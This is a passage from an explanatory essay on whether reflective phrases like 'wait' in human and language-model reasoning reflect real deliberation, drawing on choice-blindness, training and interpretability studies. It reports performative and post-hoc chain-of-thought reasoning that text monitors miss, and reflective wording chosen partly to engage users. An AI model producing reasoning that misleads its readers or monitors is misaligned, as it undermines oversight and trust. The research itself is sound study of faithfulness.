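The evidence is weaker for faces, which matter most for the word counts. In the second experiment, 23 participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swapped faces they had let pass. But they were bad at remembering these faces in general, and later identified only about half of the swaps they had objected to at the time. So they had probably noticed some of the other 48 swaps and then forgotten them. People may also feel more pressure to keep quiet when a person across the table performs a convincing card trick than when a computer shows the wrong picture.

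Other participants may have changed their minds. Someone who likes two pictures about equally can look at the wrong one, decide it is fine and describe what they like about it. Their reasons would be real, but for a judgement made a few seconds after the one they were asked about.

Both possibilities make choice blindness weaker evidence that people don't know their own minds, but they do much less to show that wording can reveal whether people are giving their real reasons. If some of the 163 swapped explanations came from people who knew they were justifying the wrong face, those people did so without hedging noticeably more. However, including them could hide a difference between real explanations and those from people who hadn't noticed the swap.

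In *How Much Do We Really Care What We Pick?*, Mouratidou, Zlatev and van de Weijer (2022) analysed explanations from 43 Greek speakers who had chosen between faces and between abstract figures. Expressions of certainty or doubt were more common after swaps than after real choices, which seems at first to contradict the word counts. However, participants had clearly or possibly noticed about half of the swaps, and the analysis included those cases, whereas Johansson and colleagues had removed detected swaps. Someone who has just said "I didn't choose this one" has an obvious reason to sound very sure or very unsure. Such words may be better evidence that a speaker has noticed a conflict than that the reasons they go on to give are true.

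Mouratidou and colleagues argue that people notice more swaps when they are more invested, meaning that the choice matters more to them. Their participants did notice swapped faces more often than swapped figures, which fits the argument if people care more about faces. They also judged investment from features of the explanations, such as addressing the experimenter or comparing both pictures, and found that seven of eleven features were more pronounced when people had noticed the swap. This evidence is weaker because people gave the explanations after seeing the swapped picture, so noticing the swap could have made them more involved. The study also did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

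The prospect of money made no clear difference to how many swaps people reported in the experiment with colour photographs. The researchers told about half of the participants that choosing the photographs others had rated higher would improve their chances of entering a raffle, though in fact they entered everyone equally. The result is weak evidence about how people behave when a choice really matters to them, because both groups said they were highly motivated, and the promised reward was for good choices rather than for objections.

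### Thinking aloud

In all these experiments people explained themselves after they had chosen. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that researchers can put more trust in what people say while they are working on a task, provided they only say what is already going through their minds. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 aloud might say "ten sixes, sixty, seven sixes, forty-two, a hundred and two". If a researcher then asks why they did it that way, they might say "I split up the 17 because round numbers are easier". To answer, the person has to recall a reason or come up with one, and that reason may not have crossed their mind while they were multiplying.

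Asking people for reasons during a task can also change how they do it. A person who has to justify every step may look for the option easiest to defend instead of the one they think is best. Ericsson and Simon therefore distinguished thinking aloud from explaining aloud, even though both happen before the answer.

Researchers can test whether thinking aloud disturbs a task by comparing people who talk with people who work in silence. Talking tends to slow people down but usually has little effect on how well they do, which supports Ericsson and Simon on this one point. The words could still be inaccurate, because a person could solve a problem as well as the silent group while leaving out important steps or mentioning some that never took place. Invented steps are a bigger problem than omissions, since a researcher can treat a record as incomplete but can't tell from it which steps were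 invented.

People tend to say "because" when they explain something, and "hmm" or "wait" when they are in the middle of a task. Evidence that explanations given afterwards are unreliable is therefore a stronger reason to doubt "because" than "wait" as a sign of deliberation. A model's chain of thought looks like thinking aloud, but parts of it may be closer to an explanation written for a reader.

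### Reflection for a grade

The eight people who knowingly justified the wrong picture had nothing to gain except finishing the experiment, but students sometimes have more at stake. Suppose a nursing course requires a weekly journal and gives marks for describing a moment when the student realized something about their own work. A student whose week went as expected still has to describe such a moment to get the marks. They can take a routine conversation with a patient, add a doubt they never had, and finish with a lesson they learned a year ago. Another student may really have changed their mind that week and still be confused about it, so their journal could read as the less reflective of the two.

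The assignment might also work as intended. A student searching the week for something to write about may notice a mistake they had overlooked, and that realization would be real even though the marks prompted it. But the teacher can't learn much from the phrase "I realized" when almost every student has a reason to write it. Notes the student made during the week, before they needed a realization, would be better evidence, as would a change in how they talk to the next patient.

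## How models learn to write reflective language

Training puts language models under much the same pressure as students who are graded on reflection. The measure of success changes from one stage of training to the next, but the usual methods never check whether the words "I realize" match anything that happened inside the model.

### What training rewards

Pre-training rewards a model for correctly predicting "wait" where people wrote it, and the reward is the same whether the model detects a slip in the calculation or relies on an easier clue, such as a chatty tone or a suspiciously large number. Detecting the slip works even when there are no other clues, so pre-training gives some reward for real error-checking.

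A model trained on another model's transcripts learns its phrasing very quickly. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 maths transcripts from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Before the training, its answers contained almost no words such as "wait" or "alternatively". Afterwards, they contained an average of 42 such words on a standard set of maths questions and 261 on problems from the AIME, a hard American competition for school students.

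The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one method of reinforcement learning, GRPO, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a score called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The mean and standard deviation are taken over all the rewards in the group. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes everything in the right answers more likely and everything in the wrong answers less likely, roughly in proportion to these advantages.

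If "wait" is equally common in right and wrong answers, the upward and downward pushes cancel out. But if it appears once in three of the four right answers and once in three of the twelve wrong ones, the upward push is three times as strong as the downward one (5.2 against 1.7). This can happen even if the word contributed nothing, because it may just be common in long, thorough answers.

### The "aha moment"

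DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipping the usual step of imitating worked examples. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required places. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model's answers became much longer.

*DeepSeek-R1* includes an excerpt from a model partway through training. While solving the equation $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$, the model interrupted its algebra to write, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started over. The paper presents this as a model learning to rethink, and calls it an aha moment for the researchers too. But the new attempt starts by squaring both sides, as the first did, and the excerpt ends before the model reaches a result or identifies a mistake.

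The broader evidence is a count of ten reflective words chosen by three experts. The list included "wait", "mistake" and "check", and even "but" and "however". Their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek inferred that the model had developed new ways of reasoning by itself, and wrote that the surge in "wait" "clearly shows the self-evolution process".

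The researchers observed that the words and the accuracy rose together. Longer answers alone may explain some of the rise in the words. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared the base model with R1-Zero on 500 maths questions and found that the average right answer had grown from 621 to 4,965 characters. If DeepSeek counted raw occurrences, the ten words may have become no more common per page. Length is a poorer explanation for "wait", which was almost never used at first and later became frequent. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, which it says led to a jump in both length and performance. The surge in "wait" began at about the same time, and *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't discuss whether it was connected to the new maximum.

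Answers may also grow longer for a reason unrelated to better thinking. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual GRPO formula divides an answer's effect by its length, so each token in a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 500. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and longer answers have more room for words like "wait".

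DeepSeek later changed the wording on purpose. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, people rewrote some of R1-Zero's transcripts in a more conversational style. Another model then rewrote more of them in that style, and people checked the results. R1 learned from these examples before its own reinforcement learning, and it uses "I" more often than R1-Zero did.

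DeepSeek's researchers explain that users find first-person reasoning more engaging. They acknowledge that this style "may elicit unwarranted trust" and that it mainly reflects their own design. An "I realize" in an R1 transcript is therefore partly the result of a product decision. DeepSeek also trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning transcripts from a version of R1, so those models could learn the style directly.

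### What base models already wrote

When Liu and colleagues ran the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base on their 500 questions, it already produced a fair number of reflective passages, some with "Aha!" or "wait". This suggests that reinforcement learning did not create the behaviour. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote the stage direction "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." There was no actual silence, so the phrase was surely an imitation of human writing. Yet the next line gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows.

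Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their count because it produced too many false positives. Even "check again" turned up in an answer that only described trying one number after another. Model families also favoured different phrases. Qwen models often wrote "recheck", for instance, and Llama models wrote "think again". The researchers suspect that the families were trained on different texts.

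*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by Essential AI, studied models that were still in pre-training. The researchers took worked solutions, introduced errors that led to a wrong answer, added "Wait," at the end and let the model continue. They tested 40 saved versions of OLMo-2, a model whose training stages are public, on six sets of questions. In 231 of the 240 combinations of version and question set, they found at least one case of reflection on a planted error. When they used the models' own wrong solutions instead, they found at least one case of reflection in 154 of the combinations.

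These figures are weaker than they sound, because one case of reflection in a set of dozens or even thousands of questions was enough for the set to count. The researchers also treated every correct answer as reflection, even if the text never mentioned an error, so a model that ignored the flawed solution and started afresh would qualify. Stronger evidence is that accuracy tended to rise with the amount of pre-training, with an average correlation of 0.76. Models can evidently begin to recover from errors before any reinforcement learning. The experiment can't show when they would write "wait" unprompted, because the researchers supplied the word.

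Kou and colleagues tracked how common the word "wait" was during the training of many open models. In OLMo-3, a successor to OLMo-2, it was very rare after the main part of pre-training, at about 0.04 per 1,000 tokens. The next stage, mid-training, used data that included reasoning transcripts, and afterwards "wait" was about a hundred times as common.

Reinforcement learning rarely introduced the word "wait". In 18 training runs that started from base models that didn't use it, accuracy rose by a median of 43 percentage points, but only one of the trained models wrote "wait" more than very rarely. Another model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, partly because its base model did badly with the prompt format, but it wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. Training on reasoning transcripts introduced the word in 13 of 14 models, and the other model used "but" and "perhaps" instead.

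Reinforcement learning could make a model that already wrote "wait" use the word more often or stop using it. In OLMo-3, the rate rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues trained a small model on 512 transcripts to teach it to write "Wait", then applied their own reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy rose from 41% to 78%, and the word disappeared. The word also nearly disappeared when they allowed much longer answers, so a lack of space wasn't the reason. They don't know which differences between the models and training methods explain the opposite results.

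All of these models were far smaller than DeepSeek-V3, so results from them can't settle what happened in R1-Zero. But together with the passages from R1-Zero's base model, they make it likely that reinforcement learning made an existing habit more common, perhaps because answers with "wait" contained real corrections and were right more often. People also learn to say "wait" by hearing others say it, and they still use it when they have noticed something. A model that learned the word by imitation may therefore also have noticed something when it writes it, but learning by imitation does make more frequent use of the word weak evidence that the model has acquired a new ability.

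### Training on altered transcripts

Researchers can find out what a model learns from reflective transcripts by damaging them and seeing what is lost. Li and colleagues did this with the transcripts from QwQ. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each altered set and averaged its scores on four maths tests:

| Training transcripts | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2 |
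| Unaltered | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other transcripts | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues give the original model's average as 56.7, but the four scores they list for it average 54.2.

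Removing all the keywords, such as "wait" and "but", lowered the model's score by 3.3 points. Much of that may be noise, since removing half of them lowered it by only 0.4 points and removing a fifth lowered it by 4.0. One of the tests, the AIME, has 30 problems, so one problem changes the AIME score by 3.3 points.

Shuffling the steps preserved the reflective words but removed most of the benefit. More than 92% of the resulting model's answers began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively". These opening words didn't mark a reconsideration of anything in the text, because there was nothing yet to reconsider. The model also referred to earlier calculations it had never made.

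Order probably matters so much because a correction depends on what came before it. In an intact transcript, "wait, that's wrong" tends to follow a mistake, so a model can predict the phrase better by learning to detect mistakes. In a shuffled transcript, the mistake may come long after the phrase, so the model learns little more than that such phrases are common.

However, shuffling also ruins ordinary derivations, in which each line follows from the last, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model lost reflection in particular. But removing "wait" can leave the second attempt after it intact. This may be why the result is compatible with *First Try Matters* (2025), which found that training on transcripts with more rounds of reflection led to higher accuracy and longer answers. Those transcripts contained more checking as well as more reflective words.

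In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's existing behaviors affect how much it improves with reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, players can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two small models of similar size received the same training. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B reached only about 30%. From the start, Qwen had checked its work and backtracked (abandoned an approach that wasn't working) more often than Llama.

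When the researchers first trained Llama on example solutions that showed these behaviours, it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. With meaningless filler of the same length, accuracy stayed at about 30 to 35%, so the extra length didn't explain the improvement. Llama also caught up after extra pre-training on maths texts with a lot of checking and backtracking, but similar texts with little of either brought only limited improvement. Both experiments suggest that a model benefits from seeing how people or other models search for a solution, even if the search fails.

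The commentary seems less necessary than the search it accompanies. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it tried combinations until one worked, without evaluating them in words. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions another attempt to replicate DeepSeek's training, in which the model learned to correct itself but didn't adopt the "Wait, wait" tone.

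### Self-correction as a figure of speech

Models learn from human writing, which also contains many corrections that were never meant to fix anything. Rhetoricians use the word *epanorthosis* for going back on something one has just said to strengthen, soften or retract it. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) recounts the Roman teacher Quintilian's observation that a speaker who pretends to regret a remark seems less calculating. Boggia's modern example is the advertising line "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation."

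Boggia contrasts this stylistic use with self-correction that contributes to the answer, as when a model writes that a result is wrong and recomputes it. Readers can sometimes tell the two apart by asking whether the rejected claim could have been the final answer. In the invented passage about the train, 4 hours and 25 minutes could have been the final answer, whereas "a course" was never a plausible final description in the advertisement. This test catches only the obvious cases, because a model could also stage a correction by first writing a plausible mistake.

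To see how often models use the stylistic kind, Boggia counted phrases of the form "not X, but Y" in texts by people and by three Claude models. In speeches, the models used 33.5 of these phrases per 10,000 words and people used 14.9. In informal answers to questions, the models used 1.3 and people used 8.2. The models seemed to use the phrasing most where it sounds impressive and to avoid it where people often qualify what they have said.

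The samples were small, and Boggia acknowledges that neither difference would remain significant after correcting for the seven genres tested. The count also left out "wait" and "actually". Boggia suspects that models overuse the figure mainly because human raters prefer confident, emphatic answers and developers train on those preferences. Testing this would require comparing these models with base models, which Boggia didn't do.

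A model can write a reflective essay about an experience it never had. Asked for a nursing student's journal, it can produce "I realized that I had stopped listening to the patient" without ever having met a patient, so the realization can't have happened to the model. The model may still have weighed several possible lessons before choosing that one, and this could count as deliberation about what to write, but "I realized" would not be a report of that deliberation.

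## What happens inside a model when its text reconsiders

Researchers can record more of what happens inside a language model as it writes "I realize" than of what happens in a person's mind. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers set by training, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and save its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, for every word. Interpreting the activations is hard because a large model computes a huge number of them per word, and none is labeled "doubt" or "option B".

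### Finding an answer before the model gives it

Boppana and colleagues made this easier by using multiple-choice questions, which have only four answers to look for. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They used three methods to estimate the model's final answer at many points in each chain of thought.

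Researchers trained a probe on activations from unfinished chains of thought to predict the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. A probe that used the activations at a single token predicted R1's MMLU answers only 32% of the time, not much better than guessing. A probe that combined the activations at all the tokens so far, and learned which ones to weight most, reached 88%. To rule out the possibility that this probe was computing the answers itself instead of reading them from the model, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it did about as badly as guessing. This check is limited because even a probe capable of solving the questions would learn nothing useful from random labels.

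*Forced answering* is a method that doesn't require a probe. The researchers cut the chain of thought short, added text that ended the reasoning and began the answer, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D. The result is what the model would answer if it had to stop there, which may not be an answer it had settled on.

The last method used only the text. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as a *monitor*. It received the chain of thought up to a given point and named the option the first model was heading for, or replied "N/A". The researchers told it not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

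Suppose the probe and forced answering both give B after the first paragraph, but the monitor can't identify the answer until the tenth. The paragraphs in between may be *performative reasoning*, text that appears to work towards an answer the model already holds with high confidence. In one example, R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability of more than 90% before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

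### Easy questions and hard ones

To measure the gap, Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly each method became more accurate over the course of a response. They calculated the difference between the slope of the monitor's accuracy and the slope for each of the other methods:

| Model and test | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
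| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near 0 means that the answer became readable in the text about as fast as it did inside the model. R1's value was close to 0 on GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU, the probe was accurate from the start and had little room to improve, while the monitor caught up as R1 wrote more. The size of the numbers suggests that the slopes are per full response. If so, the monitor gained about 42 percentage points more than the probe.

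The split between easy and hard questions is less clear for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the hard questions was still about half its gap on the easy ones. This may be partly due to the probe, which was trained on MMLU and predicted only 51% of GPT-OSS's answers on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 68% of R1's. But forced answering shows a similar split without a probe, so some of GPT-OSS's reasoning on hard questions was probably performative too.

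These figures compare speeds, so R1's 0.012 doesn't mean that the probe and the monitor were equally accurate. The probe was still ahead on hard questions. The monitor's cautious instructions must also have widened the gap, but they were the same for both tests, so they can't easily explain why the gap was so much larger on MMLU.

Whether a question is easy depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's transcripts. For the smallest, the probe's accuracy started near chance on MMLU and improved mainly in the second half of the response. So a sentence such as "let me go through the options" may be performative in a large model but part of working out the answer in a small one.

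### Reconsideration in confident responses

If phrases like "wait" and "I just realized" were only a habit of style, they should be as common when a model is sure of its answer as when it isn't. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label each paragraph of the chains of thought. Gemini flagged three kinds of *inflection*: reconsiderations, realizations and backtracks. Its instructions listed "Wait", "Hmm" and "I just realized" as cues but asked it to flag only genuine changes of course. A "wait" that Gemini would not have flagged may therefore be weaker evidence than these results suggest.

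The researchers then picked out the responses in which the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or more and never fell below that. On MMLU, 215 of R1's 522 responses were always confident in this sense. The table gives the share of steps that Gemini flagged:

| | Always confident | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realizations | 0.004 | 0.009 |
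| Backtracks | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| All inflections | 0.020 | 0.045 |

Inflections were a little over twice as common in the responses that were not always confident. GPT-OSS showed a similar pattern, with 0.053 in its 124 always-confident responses and 0.096 in the other 390. This is evidence against the words being pure habit.

However, the abstract says that inflections occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probes show large belief shifts. A twofold difference doesn't support that. The comparison also doesn't single out large shifts, since a response would count as not always confident even if the probe's confidence only rose from 85% to 99%.

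### How much one flagged step tells a reader

These rates can go into Bayes' theorem in place of invented ones. Suppose someone picks one of R1's 522 responses at random, then picks one of its steps at random, and finds that Gemini flagged it. Before they see the step, the probability that the response was not always confident is 307/522, or about 59%. The flagged step multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

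$$\frac{307}{215} \times \frac{0.045}{0.020} \approx 1.43 \times 2.25 \approx 3.2$$

Odds of 3.2 to 1 equal a probability of about 76%, so about one in four steps found this way would come from an always-confident response, which is hard to reconcile with "almost exclusively". For GPT-OSS, the same calculation raises the probability from 76% to 85%.

Readers usually see a whole response rather than one random step, and a single reconsideration is weaker evidence in a long response. Suppose every response had 50 steps and inflections occurred independently. At R1's rates, 64% of always-confident responses would contain at least one inflection, as would 90% of the others. Finding one would raise the probability that the response was not always confident only from 59% to 67%. Finding none would lower it to 28%, so under these assumptions the absence of inflections is the stronger evidence. In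 practice, one inflection probably makes another more likely, so the true figures will differ.

Uncertainty counts as deliberation only if it involves rival answers and affects the final one, so a 76% probability that a response was not always confident is not a 76% probability that the model deliberated. The probe's confidence in B might start at 80% only because the signal is faint early on, with no rival answer involved. Or the model might waver between B and C without this affecting its final answer. An always-confident response, on the other hand, might contain a real check that would have changed the answer if it had found a mistake.

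### Whether the word and the change come together

Inflections could be more common in uncertain responses without occurring when the model's answer changes. Boppana and colleagues looked for places where the probability of the leading answer shifted by at least 20% from one step to the next, and checked whether inflections tended to occur within ten steps of these shifts.

On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as in stretches without one, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS reconsidered after 59% of shifts on MMLU and in 35% of stretches without one, but the trend reversed on GPQA-Diamond. There were also signs that GPT-OSS's inflections came before shifts. Changing the size of the window or the shift changed the pattern substantially, and the researchers concluded that their method found no consistent relationship in time between inflections and shifts.

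In individual cases, the text and the probe's prediction can change together. In one example, R1 was asked what Python 3 would do with a line of code written for Python 2. The probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched. But the researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

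In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three smaller models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning, to find where each model settled on its answer. They left out questions that a model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Confidence in the final answer often jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. This boundary typically came after 13% to 23% of the chain of thought in Google's Gemma model, and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B.

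They then counted sentences that opened with words like "wait", "but" and "check". These were about as common after the boundary as before it, and no word's frequency shifted in the same direction in all three models. So a reader could infer very little from a "wait" alone about whether the model's answer was still open.

This doesn't contradict the twofold difference in R1. A hard question might lead a model to write "wait" more often throughout its response, including after it has settled on an answer. The word would then be evidence that the question was hard for the model, but little evidence of when the answer changed.

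Errors in the text after the boundary can still change the answer, although Scalena and colleagues describe that text as having little or no influence on it. In one test they altered half of the numbers in that part of GPT-OSS's responses to hard maths problems, and 28% of the answers changed even though everything up to the boundary was intact. Forced answering also misses some changes, because a sentence can make a model less sure without changing the answer it would give if it had to stop.

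The same word may have a different function before and after such a jump in an answer's probability. *Oops, Wait* (2026) calls a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall", which re-evaluates an answer already reached. The labels depend on where the word falls relative to the jump, so a reader who has only the text can't apply them directly.

Some models do change preference repeatedly before they settle. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that models choosing actions switched preference six times on average before committing to one, and that about half of the reasoning typically came after they had committed. In a sample of about 1,000 decisions, the models named a direction as their answer in the text only 29 times before commitment and 1,751 times after it. Checking the text for changes in the stated answer would therefore have missed most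 of the switching.

Reconsideration can happen without any text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in their activations instead of writing out steps. In 32% of cases, one answer led for at least three steps before another replaced it and became final. A model may therefore have changed its answer even if its output contains no "wait", although models that write out their working may do less of this silently.

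### Decisions that can be read before the reasoning

If a model decides before it writes anything, its later reflection can't have produced the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues looked for such early decisions in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. The researchers trained a probe on the models' activations just before the first word of reasoning.

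The probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random case in which the model goes on to use a tool than to a random case in which it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC was over 0.9 for both models on both sets of requests. The probe's predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The first and last readings agreed in over 80% of cases. In the rest, either the reasoning changed the decision or one of the readings was wrong.

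However, a probe could score high even if the model had not yet decided. In one of the two sets, the requests without a suitable tool came from a separate collection. A probe that detected only whether the tools matched the request could predict the model's choice quite well.

Mendi and Bent (2026) checked for this problem in *Why2Speak*. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe scored 0.664 and a simple classifier given only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, a difference well within the uncertainty. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

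That looks like a decision made late in the reasoning, though the probe may partly be detecting the model's own words, since by the end the model has usually written down what it is going to do. The researchers tested only four points during the reasoning, on 196 examples. They found a modest early signal when they used full conversations instead of shortened ones.

The two studies' findings may conflict less than they seem to. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose to speak in almost every case, so it had no useful decision to store in advance. When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to decide directly, a probe could read its decision almost perfectly before the model answered. Early decisions seem more likely when a model can do the task without reasoning, which fits R1's results on easy and hard questions.

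*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found the same pattern in five small models that were not specially trained to reason at length. Probes predicted the models' yes-or-no answers before the reasoning began, with scores above 0.9 on most tasks. On logic puzzles, where reasoning generally helped most, the scores were only 0.69 to 0.88.

A model's answer may change even when probes can read it clearly early on. On questions about historical anachronisms, the probes scored about 0.99 or higher. But when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of the tested answers. The answer was predictable because the model's own reasoning would normally support it, but different reasoning could overturn it.

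*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on arithmetic problems, models could often give the right answer straight after the question but became less able to do so partway through their working. They settled on a stable answer only near the end. A researcher who tested these models only at the start would have concluded that the working was unnecessary.

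### Readable information need not be used

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. As Mendi and Bent put it, "Decodability does not establish use." Similarly, a recording of the sounds in someone's bedroom could often let us predict whether they will take an umbrella, because it picks up the sound of rain. But they may have decided from a weather forecast without hearing the rain.

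A failed probe isn't conclusive either. The single-token probe detected almost nothing in R1's activations, while the one that combined many tokens predicted most of the answers. With only the single-token probe, R1 would have seemed to decide much later than it did.

*Steering* tests more directly whether a model uses information in its activations. Researchers change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activations before responses that used a tool and subtracted the average before responses that didn't. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that can be added to the activations to push the model towards using a tool, or subtracted to push it away. They report that steering changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the set of requests. Adding a direction from an unrelated task changed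 no decisions.

So the direction influences the decision, though in many cases pushing the model along it didn't change the answer. Cox and colleagues found that pushes along their probes' directions changed answers more often than random pushes of the same size. However, strong random pushes changed up to about half of the answers, as would happen if the damage left the model guessing between yes and no. In the one reasoning model they tested, neither kind of push changed many answers.

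The steered responses also contain some misleading reflection. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", its only available tool was for setting the volume, and the model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When the researchers steered it towards using a tool, it wrote "Wait, maybe they want to play the baby Shark song" and set the volume to 100. The difference came from the steering, although the "wait" reads like a second look at the request.

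Steering the model away from a tool had a different effect. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally ran a search after a few sentences. When steered, it wrote almost three times as much, including a question about whether it also needed the name of the state and a "Hmm", before asking the user for more details. The hesitation may have only made a decision forced by the steering look considered. But the request clearly called for a search, so the steering could also have created a real conflict inside the model, which the "Hmm" may have reflected. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

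### Turning reflection up and down

Steering can also target reflection itself. *From Emergence to Control* describes how to find a direction for it. The researchers collected a model's activations at the token just before each "wait", which was often a full stop. They compared these with activations at the same kinds of token where no reflection followed within the next 100 tokens. The difference between the two averages is the reflection direction, $v$. They then adjusted the activations $h$ in one layer of the model as it wrote:

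$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

The product $h \cdot v$ measures how far the activations already point along the reflection direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A positive $\alpha$ pushes activations that point towards reflection further towards it, and activations that point away further away. A small negative $\alpha$ reduces how far they point in either direction. The formula therefore scales an existing signal rather than adding the same amount of reflection at every word.

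In a small model trained on R1's transcripts, turning the signal up raised the average length of answers to maths problems from 4,755 to 9,458 tokens, and turning it down reduced it to 3,716. Accuracy changed by a few points at most. The base model behind it, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote reflective words in only 0.6% of its answers, but in 18.6% when given the trained model's working up to just before a "wait". The base model's activations also differed clearly between cases where it went on to reflect and cases where it didn't.

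Something inside these models therefore comes before "wait" and affects how they continue, but it is less clear that it is doubt. The researchers used the word "wait" to choose the activations, so their direction captures whatever tends to come before the word, including mere habit. They point out that the direction is unlike the model's stored representation of the word, and that a direction found on science questions also works on maths. But both could also be true of a direction that reflects only a habit of writing "wait" after finishing a calculation.

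*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) has a related problem. It measures backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", although the researchers compared the counts with judgements by people and another model. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) found several internal features that make "wait" more or less likely. Changing them led a model to start over, recall facts, express uncertainty or double-check. A single direction for reflection may therefore combine several processes that use the same word.

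The best way to avoid this circularity is to find a direction without using reflective words. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They had each of three models rate its confidence from 0 to 9 whenever it proposed an answer, then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ones. Steering towards lower confidence raised the probability that the next word would be one like "wait", "but" or "hmm" by 36 to 42 percentage points, while steering towards higher confidence lowered it by 22 to 34 points.

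This is some of the strongest evidence that "wait" can express something like uncertainty, because the researchers defined confidence separately from the words it turned out to affect. A direction built from the difference between final and earlier proposals also changed how often the models backtracked and wrote "wait", but it had little effect on the confidence they reported.

Lower confidence rarely led these models to a different answer. In about 87% of responses, they proposed the same answer several times and no other. At least half of the proposals before the last one were immediately followed by a word like "wait", so most of this rechecking returned to the same answer. That alone doesn't make the rechecking performative, since a person can also check a sum and find that it was correct.

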